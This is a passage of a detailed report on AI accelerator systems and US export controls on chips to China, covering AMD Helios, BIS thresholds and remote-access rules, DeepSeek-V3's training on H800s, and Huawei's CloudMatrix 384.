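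Helios's delivery dates were in dispute for much of the year. SemiAnalysis reported that the MI455X might be late, and AMD replied that Helios was on target for the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. The Next Web expected only engineering samples in 2026, with mass production in the second quarter of 2027. But in July AMD said the racks were in full production and would start shipping by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026).

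AMD seems to have kept to that. On November 3 its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the company had begun shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks online, according to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. She expected many more in the fourth quarter, when HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro would start shipping their versions. Some of the racks she described as online may still be in trials. Meta was testing early systems, according to a Reuters report cited by 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*.

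The large deployments are planned for 2027. Anthropic alone has agreed to take up to 2 gigawatts, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). In the third quarter, AMD's entire data-centre business, including ordinary processors, brought in $8.5 billion, less than half of what Nvidia's Vera Rubin earned in its first quarter on sale.

Helios reached customers more than a year after Nvidia's first 72-GPU racks, a substantial delay for a company with good chips, money and willing suppliers. The rack was not the only cause, because AMD was also designing a new GPU at the time.

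### What a competitor can buy

The table lists the main parts of the two systems.

| Part | Google | AMD | Available from suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing and memory | TSMC; HBM3E | Outside wafers and packaging; HBM4 | Yes, but supply is tight |
| High-speed signalling | Link circuits on the TPU itself | UALink messages over Ethernet | Partly; the chip designer has to integrate it |
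| Switch chips | None inside the torus | Ethernet switch from HPE and Broadcom | Yes for Ethernet; UALink switches are only emerging |
| Optics | Own mirror switches, fibre between racks | Copper inside the rack | Transceivers yes; Google designed its own mirror switches |
| Network cards | For links between pods | AMD's own Pensando cards | Yes |
| Cooling | Own liquid cooling, fourth generation | Liquid cooling | Yes |
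| Compiler | XLA | ROCm | Much of the code is open, but each new chip needs its own work |
| Communication library | Built into Google's TPU software | RCCL | As for the compiler |

Circuits at a chip's edge handle high-speed signalling, sending hundreds of gigabits per second through a wire. A compiler translates a developer's program into instructions for a particular chip, and a communication library carries out operations such as all-reduce on a particular network.

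Even Google relies a lot on suppliers. Broadcom has helped it design TPUs since 2015, and MediaTek has joined for the eighth generation. A company with money and good suppliers can get most of the hardware in the table, and AMD shows that it can use an existing type of switch when the one it wants isn't ready.

Software takes longer than hardware to make competitive. Google trains its own models with JAX, a framework it developed alongside the TPU, but most outside developers use PyTorch. According to SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), Google is replacing TorchAX, its previous software layer for running PyTorch on TPUs, with a native one called TorchTPU. Native PyTorch support was still a preview in April 2026, more than ten years after Google began work on TPUs. The hardware had been competitive for years. SemiAnalysis found that Ironwood gave up to 50%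 more performance per dollar on inference than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

An operator can buy the switch, but it also has to learn which faults occur in its own cluster and write the software to handle them. Google introduced the mirrors in its third TPU supercomputer, after learning from TPU v3 that one missing part could hold up a thousand chips. Vahdat describes software that now detects a bad link and routes data around it without stopping the job.

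### Do open standards lower the barrier?

AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* presents Helios as a blueprint that other manufacturers can turn into their own products, based on open standards for the rack and both networks. A new chip designer could in principle adopt UALink, buy switches from one company and racks from another, and skip much of the work that Nvidia did alone. AMD announced Helios in mid-2025 and began shipping it a little over a year later. Its customers are also helping with the software. OpenAI is adapting its Triton programming tools to AMD's GPUs, and Anthropic's Claude models are helping to write ROCm code. If AI can do much of that work, the software barrier could fall quickly for everyone, including companies that can't buy advanced chips.

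UALink also has plenty of company. Xu and colleagues compare eleven families of scale-up links, several of them with public specifications:

- Broadcom published SUE, which runs over Ethernet and supports up to 1,024 accelerators, and supporting products are already available.
- The Open Compute Project released ESUN, another Ethernet-based design, in March 2026.
- Alibaba Cloud and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute lead the ETH+ consortium, which has documented a two-tier design called UPN 512.
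- Huawei has published the specification of Unified Bus, its own link.

Chinese companies therefore don't need access to NVLink, or even to UALink, to learn how to design a scale-up network.

The evidence from products is weaker. Well over a year after the first UALink specification, AMD still shipped its flagship rack with Ethernet switches, and Xu and colleagues describe UALink's products and interoperability as emerging. Having many standards also has a drawback, because each needs its own switches, testing and software. Several borrow Ethernet's signalling, but equipment built for one won't necessarily work with another.

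Companies that rely on the same suppliers can be held back by the same shortages. When an analyst asked whether AMD could sell more if it had more components, Su spoke of working with suppliers to secure wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and memory. Every company in the market needs these components. An open standard probably saves a newcomer some years of design work on the link, but the newcomer still has to obtain the chips that use it. AMD could fall back on an advanced Ethernet switch because HPE and Broadcom were willing and free to provide one. A competitor under export restrictions may have to make that switch itself, along with the accelerators and their memory.

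## US export controls: what the rules restrict

The US government limits Chinese training clusters mainly by limiting the chips that go into them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets technical thresholds, and companies need a licence to export chips above them to China. For the most powerful chips, BIS applies a presumption of denial, which means it normally refuses the licence. BIS has changed what it measures several times since 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below the limits.

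### October 2022: arithmetic and links

Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of these thresholds:

- It can exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting memory. This is a two-way figure, equal to 300 GB/s each way.
- Its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, come to at least 4,800.

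Multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation puts different number formats on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores the same as one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

Nvidia's A100 barely reached both thresholds. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections carry 600 GB/s two-way. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, with the same arithmetic speed but 400 GB/s two-way links. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

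The link threshold restricted clusters by limiting the link bandwidth of each chip. In the earlier Llama example, sending the data for one all-reduce takes about 1.0 ms on an H100 and 2.4 ms on an H800. The slower transfer is a real handicap for tensor parallelism, but a developer can design a model and its software around it, as DeepSeek did with V3.

### October 2023: two new measures

A year later, BIS had learned that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", a description that fits the A800 and H800. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it dropped the link threshold and introduced two measures:

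total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bits per operation

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in mm²

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition. Data sheets count it as two operations, so TPP is normally the data-sheet figure times the number of bits, as before. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest result. The die area includes only processor dies made with the three-dimensional transistors found in chips of about 16 nanometres and finer.

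| TPP and performance density | Sales to China of chips for data centres |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| Anything lower | No licence needed under this rule |

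(Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Above it, the seller can use the notification procedure.)

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, shows how the formulas work. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of about 814 mm²:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is just below 2,400 and its performance density is below 3.2, so it needed no licence under the new thresholds. The H100 has a die of the same size but a TPP of 15,824 and a performance density of 19.4.

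BIS added the density measure because a buyer could otherwise avoid a TPP limit by using a larger number of smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, but the density would still be 19.4, so BIS would restrict the pieces too. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are exempt from these limits, whatever their density. A buyer would need almost ten of them to match one H100, or more than 180,000 for Llama 3.1's 60-day run.

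### What dropping the link test did

In the H800 and then the H20, Nvidia reduced whatever BIS was measuring at the time and kept the rest. The H800 had the same arithmetic throughput as the H100 but less than half its link bandwidth. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic throughput, but it has the same link bandwidth and more memory.

Regulating a cluster through its chips has a general problem, because a threshold on one property leaves a designer free to improve the others. The October 2023 rule was still much stricter than the first one. Under Xu and colleagues' assumptions, Llama 3.1's training run would take about 123,000 H20s instead of 18,478 H100s. But the rule did not limit how many H20s a company could buy or how it could connect them.

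### Memory and chipmaking tools

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. A memory stack needs a licence if its bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, delivers about 819 GB/s from roughly 120 mm², or nearly 7 GB/s per square millimetre, so the rule covers it. This limit applies to memory that a company buys separately to build its own accelerators. Memory packaged with a processor follows the rules for the processor, so every H20 that Nvidia sold to China included 96 GB of HBM.

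The October 2022 rule also restricts the supply of tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It covers logic chips that are 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or that use three-dimensional transistors, as well as ordinary memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or finer and flash memory with at least 128 layers. US citizens and companies need a licence to support such production even when they supply no American goods. Together with the HBM threshold, these limits affect how many accelerators China can make for itself.

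The rules also limit a Chinese designer's ability to order restricted chips from foreign factories. BIS claims authority over some products made abroad with American technology, including, in practice, the output of the leading chip factories. In January 2025 it told these factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they have specified grounds to think otherwise. A November 2026 rule narrowed those grounds, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

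### The diffusion rule

Before January 2025, BIS had mostly set limits for individual products and destinations. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued that month in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. About 18 close allies would have faced few restrictions. Most other countries would each have had an allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The rule would also have covered the weights of the most heavily trained closed models.

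Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026.

In the meantime it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China needed a licence. BIS had introduced that requirement in November 2023, but the diffusion rule had moved it into the section that BIS was no longer enforcing. On May 31, 2026, in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the agency confirmed that the requirement still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement might have let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without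 licences, while Trump officials disputed that a gap had ever existed. (The dates don't give 18 months, since the guidance came less than 17 months after the diffusion rule and about a year after the decision not to enforce it.)

### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 was unrestricted until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export that chip and others with similar memory or link bandwidth. The October 2023 formulas did not include either property. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

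On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the United States taking 25%. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule in January. BIS now reviews license applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

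| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The exporter must declare the chip's link bandwidth, and an independent American laboratory must check it, but BIS sets no limit on it. Memory bandwidth has replaced link bandwidth as the second threshold. This seems reasonable for restricting inference, which depends heavily on memory, but it does little to restrict how well a large cluster trains models.

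The rule also caps the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send China up to 500,000, enough for 27 simultaneous training runs the size of Llama 3.1's. The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any American orders or take factory capacity from them.

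Other conditions concern who uses the chips. The exporter has to rule out military users and list any remote customers from China and seven other places. A cloud company that receives the chips may not give undisclosed users models trained on them unless BIS agrees. The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Malaysia.

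For the Llama run, a competitor that obtains H200s would need about a fifth fewer chips than one using Huawei's 910C, but 2.3 times as many as a company using B200s.

### Renting the chips instead

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in a third country could therefore legally buy H100s or B200s and let a Chinese developer train on them.

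A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any destination if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 758 H100s or 333 B200s, fewer than five NVL72 racks. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one.

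BIS controls the sale or transfer of a chip and considers what the parties know about its future use, but it has not declared that renting out a chip is itself an export. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies if an operator later changes its customers, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may challenge them.

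The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

As of December 2026, a Chinese developer can apply for H200s to use in China. Applications for B200s there face a presumption of denial, and renting a large number of B200s abroad requires a licence. The January policy on the H200 apparently still stands, since Morrison Foerster's summary of the November changes does not include it.

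### What a competitor can still get

The controls also apply to larger products that contain restricted chips, so an NVL72 rack needs a licence because of the GPUs inside it. A rack of unrestricted or domestic accelerators needs no licence, however many it contains. The rules on AI chips do not limit the number of chips in a scale-up domain or the layout of the network.

Switch chips fall outside the main thresholds because they do little arithmetic. BIS lists chips with two-way bandwidth of at least 150 GB/s in a lower category, but that listing alone requires a licence only for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The AI chip rules set no specific limit on ordinary optical transceivers. The controls do not cover published designs, such as the UALink specification and Nvidia's open rack designs.

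Two other rules narrow these gaps. Companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist, need licences for a much wider range of American goods, and Huawei has been on it since 2019. BIS also restricts parts for any Chinese "supercomputer", and this can cover parts that are otherwise free to export. These rules make it harder to buy American switches, but they can't stop a competitor from designing its own.

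### How many restricted chips reached China anyway

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to a summary on the news site AIAIAI.FYI. That would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the power Colossus 1 needed for each one in 2024, or about 1.8 million at the lower power Colossus 2 needs. The higher figure is more than Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

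This is a single estimate, and it's unclear whether it includes A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold legally before BIS restricted them. Prosecutions show that smuggling happens but not how common it is. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, only a few thousand chips. Some suspected cases remain unresolved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats have asked for records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into the Singapore company Megaspeed and the possible diversion of Nvidia chips.

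The scale of overseas renting is just as uncertain. BIS did not estimate it when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). In the first weeks after the rule took effect, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. This suggests that Chinese customers rented, or planned to rent, a lot of computing abroad, although some of the delayed business may resume once operators get licences.

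Smuggled chips are also less useful for a large training run than the same number bought openly, because they may arrive in small batches of different models and without Nvidia's support. A rented cluster comes with a working network and an operator who knows how to run it, so for training, the November rule may matter more than better policing of smugglers.

### Limiting clusters instead of chips

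A per-chip threshold doesn't match the danger very well. A university with eight H100s can't train a frontier model, while a company with 123,000 H20s could train Llama 3.1 405B in two months. A limit on total computing power would restrict the company but not the university. Big clusters are also harder to hide than chips, since outsiders can spot them on satellite images, as Epoch AI does.

BIS has experimented with limits on total computing power since 2022. Its supercomputer rule covers machines that reach 100 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Around 1,500 H100s in that space would be covered. But AI training mostly uses 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and an operator could spread the machines over a larger space. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) instead let whole data centres in certain countries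 qualify in advance for chip deliveries. The diffusion rule's national allowances and the new limit of 12 million TPP are also based on total computing power.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. BIS can check a shipment before it leaves the United States, but it can't inspect or close a cluster in China. It could threaten to cut off future chips, but that would have little effect on an owner that uses Chinese ones. A company can also split its purchase into small orders from several subsidiaries and combine the chips later.

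BIS has more influence abroad because data centres there want to keep buying American chips. But an operator may not know who a customer is acting for, and any fixed limit still allows some training below it. On 758 H100s, a run like Llama 3.1's would take about four years, but one like Beam's would take about four months.

A developer could also rent just under the limit from two unrelated operators and connect the sites itself. With data parallelism, the sites would exchange gradients only once per update. For Llama 3.1, with its batch of 16 million tokens, the gradients come to about 810 GB, which would take 16 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit line, compared with about 65 seconds of computing. For the sparse Beam model, with the same batch, the exchange would take 20 seconds and the computing 4, so the developer would need several such lines or a method that exchanges gradients less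 often. The new rule counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, but the two operators might not know that their sites are linked.

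## DeepSeek-V3: training on GPUs with slower links

The first US chip rule still let Chinese companies buy chips with almost the same arithmetic speed as an H100 if they accepted slower links. In 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, used 2,048 such chips, Nvidia H800s, to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. It described the run in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and drew lessons for chip designers a year later. BIS has since dropped the link threshold, so the run is now mainly useful as a historical test of restricting links alone.

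### The H800

Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023 and had to stop exporting it that October. The H800 took only minor re-engineering, and Nvidia could turn an A100 into an A800 by blowing fuses on the chip. US officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip for China, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

| | H100 | H800 |
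|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Links inside the server | 450 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Network port | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s |

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice DeepSeek got about 160 GB/s from the links inside the server and about 40 GB/s from the network. According to The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, Nvidia also capped the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training doesn't need, at 1 trillion FLOP/s.

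(The think tank IFP believes that DeepSeek's cluster probably breached the separate US rule on supercomputers. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2,048 H800s reach only about 2 petaFLOP/s, far below the limit of 100. IFP's method counts TF32, a shortened 32-bit format, and by that measure they reach about 1,000, five times the 32-bit limit.)

A dense model like Llama 3.1 405B could still have been trained over the slower links, but each forward and backward pass would have taken up to about a fifth longer. In the earlier example, the 504 all-reduces would take about 1.2 seconds on H800s instead of half a second, while the arithmetic takes at least 2.5 seconds on either chip.

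DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power to get the same results. CSIS attributes this to the use of H800s, but the H800's slower links can't account for a factor of four. Even a job that only sent data between GPUs in the same server would take only 2.25 times as long.

### Dividing the model without tensor parallelism

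DeepSeek avoided the problem by training V3 without tensor parallelism. It divided the model's 61 layers into 16 pipeline stages of about four layers each, and 64 GPUs in eight servers shared each stage. Each GPU held four of the 256 experts in each of its stage's mixture-of-experts layers, plus its own copy of the parts of those layers that every token uses. It processed its own text and sent a token to another GPU in the stage only when the token needed an expert held there.

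One copy of the model therefore took 16 × 64 = 1,024 GPUs, and the cluster ran two copies. Memory alone would have required far fewer, since the training state would fit on 168 H800s at 16 bytes per parameter.

Without tensor parallelism, though, each GPU has to hold the activations for whole layers. DeepSeek saved memory by recomputing some results that take little compute during the backward pass instead of storing them, keeping others in 8-bit form, and halving the precision of the optimiser's running averages.

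This division of the model removed the all-reduces inside each layer but created a lot of traffic between experts, most of it between servers.

### Sending 512 tokens to their experts

The earlier estimate by Xu and colleagues for 512 tokens counts eight experts per token, 7,168 numbers for each expert and two bytes per number:

512 × 8 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 58.7 MB

About as much comes back, for a total of 117 MB per chip in each layer. Leaving out fixed delays, the time depends on the link:

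| Link | Bandwidth | Time for 117 MB |
|---|---|---|
| B200 in an NVL72 rack | 900 GB/s | 0.13 ms |
| H100, inside the server | 450 GB/s | 0.26 ms |
| H800, inside the server | 200 GB/s | 0.59 ms |
| H100 or H800, over the network | 50 GB/s | 2.35 ms |

In the forward pass, an H800 needs at least 0.63 ms for an average layer's arithmetic on these tokens. Nvidia's cut to the H800's link speed adds 0.33 ms to an exchange inside a server, but an exchange over the network takes 2.35 ms with either an H800 or an H100. For a group of 64 GPUs in eight-GPU servers, the network was therefore the bigger problem, and an American company using H100s would have had the same problem.

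DeepSeek reduced the network traffic in two ways. It sent tokens out as 8-bit numbers and kept 16 bits only for the results coming back, which brought the total down from 117 MB to 88 MB. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers:

1. The model scores all 256 experts for the token.
2. For each server, it adds up the two highest scores among the 32 experts there.
3. It picks the four servers with the highest totals and chooses the eight best experts on them.
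4. The token crosses the network once per server, and a GPU there forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs with the chosen experts.
5. GPUs in each server add up their experts' results before returning them, so these also cross the network only once per server.

Cutting the maximum from eight crossings each way to four reduces the 88 MB to 44 MB, which takes about 1.1 ms at the 40 GB/s DeepSeek got in practice. Most of this saving doesn't depend on the limit. Eight experts chosen at random would be on 5.3 different servers on average, so sending each token only once per server would already remove a third of the crossings. The limit of four removes about a quarter of the rest.

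NVLink had spare bandwidth in this design. A token needs two experts per server on average, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates that NVLink could forward it to 3.2 experts per server in the time the token takes to cross the network. V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token without increasing communication time. Although the US rule had slowed NVLink, these links were not the bottleneck, and the faster ones in an H100 would have made little difference to these exchanges.

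Popular experts could still have caused congestion. DeepSeek added a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts, but not when weighting their outputs. After every training step, it lowered the bias for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

### Computing while the data travels

DeepSeek estimated that, even with less traffic, data exchanges between GPUs took about as long as the computing. If the GPUs had waited for every exchange, they would have been idle about half the time.

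DeepSeek's solution, a schedule called DualPipe, gives each GPU two portions of text, one in the forward pass and the other in the backward pass. While one portion's tokens travel to or from their experts, the GPU processes the other. DeepSeek reports that nearly all of the exchanges overlapped with computation this way. DualPipe also reduced pipeline bubbles, which took 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second training step in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

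DualPipe feeds text into the pipeline from both ends, so the GPUs have to store two copies of the parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that this two-way feeding later proved unnecessary.

Moving the data also took up 20 of the H800's 132 cores (called streaming multiprocessors), which DeepSeek set aside to forward tokens, copy data and add up results. That left 15% fewer cores for arithmetic. DeepSeek's engineers wrote custom low-level instructions so that the communication would interfere less with the other cores.

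8-bit arithmetic helped make up for this, because the H800 can do it twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. But an 8-bit number covers such a narrow range that one unusually large value can force the software to round many others to zero. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale factor for every 128 activations and every 128 × 128 block of weights. The H800 also adds up 8-bit products with too little precision, causing errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums to more precise registers at regular intervals.

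DeepSeek kept sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the choice of experts, in 16-bit or 32-bit form. Before the main run, it tested this mixed-precision method on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

V3's training reached 39% or 44% of the H800's 16-bit peak, depending on how one counts the arithmetic in attention. Meta reached 41% on H100s, but the similar figures don't rule out a slowdown from V3's slower links, because Meta used 16-bit arithmetic, while V3 did most of its work in 8-bit. V3 reached only about a fifth of the H800's 8-bit peak.

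### What the $5.6 million covers

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining took 54 days on the 2,048 GPUs. CSIS points out that if DeepSeek had used banned H100s, it would have had a reason to hide them, but the published numbers are consistent. Zhao and colleagues measured 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. DeepSeek therefore didn't need a larger or faster cluster to finish in that time.

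The $2 is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek states that the total leaves out earlier research and test runs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* adds that the total leaves out the cost of owning the hardware, and that developing V3's memory-saving form of attention alone took a team several months. A site with 2,048 GPUs would cost about $109 million at Colossus 1's cost per chip. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on GPU servers and had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s.

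The final run still took only about one-eleventh as many GPU-hours as Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million, as Willison points out in *DeepSeek v3*. V3-Base, the model before post-training, beat Llama's base model on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, scoring 61.6% against 49.0% on a set of mathematics problems.

Nearly all of the saving came from the sparse design, as with Beam. With 37 billion active parameters, V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Llama needed 11.5 times as much. The two runs did about the same amount of computation per GPU-hour.

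### Larger clusters and weaker chips

V3 shows that a capable developer can design around slower links when training on about 2,000 GPUs. The analyst Ben Thompson, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), argued that DeepSeek's decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". The absence of tensor parallelism fits that claim, but the limit of four servers and the overlap of communication with computing mainly deal with the network between servers, which was just as slow for many owners of H100s.

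Repeating the run on 50 times as many chips, about 102,000, would raise problems that DeepSeek didn't face:

- Each training step used 15,360 sequences of text, or 63 million tokens. That gave each of the cluster's 128 parallel pipelines 120 sequences. With 6,400 pipelines, each would get two or three, far too few to keep 16 stages busy.
- DeepSeek's two-layer network can connect at most 16,384 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a third layer of switches would raise the network's cost per GPU from $4,390 to $7,500.
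- At Llama 3.1's failure rate, interruptions would come every half hour instead of about once a day.

A larger model would help with the pipelines, because each copy would use more GPUs. DeepSeek also expects the overlap to keep working in larger models, as long as the ratio of computing to communication stays constant. Faster chips would change that ratio. If the GPUs computed as fast as a B200 but kept the same links and network, the exchanges would take 2.3 times as long as the computing, and the GPUs would spend more than half their time waiting. So a fixed limit on links would probably have become more restrictive with each generation of chips.

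DeepSeek was already short of chips in 2024. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek deployed only a little over 2,000 GPUs on a network designed for up to 16,384 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". In a July 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

Slow computation is also much harder to design around than slow links. On 2,048 H20s, which have the H100's full link bandwidth, V3's pretraining would take almost a year at the same utilisation. Finishing in 54 days would require about 13,700 H20s. Communication between chips would be easier to overlap with the slower computation, but a schedule like DualPipe only reduces the time chips spend waiting.

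### What DeepSeek asked chipmakers for

DeepSeek's two papers also contain a list of requests to hardware designers. Several would move work that DeepSeek did in software into the chips and the network:

- A separate processor should handle communication, so that all 132 cores can do arithmetic.
- The links inside a server and the network between servers should work as one system, with hardware that forwards, copies and adds up tokens along the way.
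- Chips should add up 8-bit products more precisely and apply the scale factors themselves. Nvidia's Blackwell chips now support such scale factors.
- Hardware should compress data before sending it. DeepSeek tested a compact number format of its own but gave it up because converting the numbers in software could add 50–100% to the cost of an exchange.
- Chips should detect silent data corruption, and vendors should supply tools that let customers check for it.
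- Ethernet switches should have shorter delays and route data around congestion. DeepSeek used InfiniBand, which was faster but considerably more expensive.

DeepSeek also wanted wider scale-up domains, mainly for running models. Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication over their 50 GB/s network limits V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user. The theoretical limit in an NVL72 would be about 1,200. They mention Huawei's Unified Bus as one of several recent attempts to join scale-up and scale-out networks.

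## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and SuperPoDs: more chips to offset weaker ones

Huawei has the opposite problem from DeepSeek, which had fast chips with slow links. It builds very good networks, but its Ascend chips are much slower than Nvidia's because it can't use the most advanced chip factories. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. CloudMatrix 384, launched in March 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C chips in one scale-up domain, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's NVL72. Huawei calls the hardware the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, and CloudMatrix 384 is the cloud service that runs on it. Huawei has since announced SuperPoDs of up to 8,192 and 15,488 chips.

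### One CloudMatrix against one NVL72

The table compares CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 from the same period. The power figures are common estimates, and PFLOP/s is short for petaFLOP/s.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic per chip | 0.78 PFLOP/s | 2.5 PFLOP/s |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic in total | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s |
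| Link bandwidth per chip | 0.39 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth in total | 150 TB/s | 65 TB/s |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 145 kW |
| Power per chip | 1.5 kW | 2.0 kW |

Each Ascend chip is less than a third as fast as Nvidia's GPU, but CloudMatrix 384 has 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's system, so its peak speed is 1.7 times as high. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, add that it has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. They consider Huawei a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in scale-up systems.

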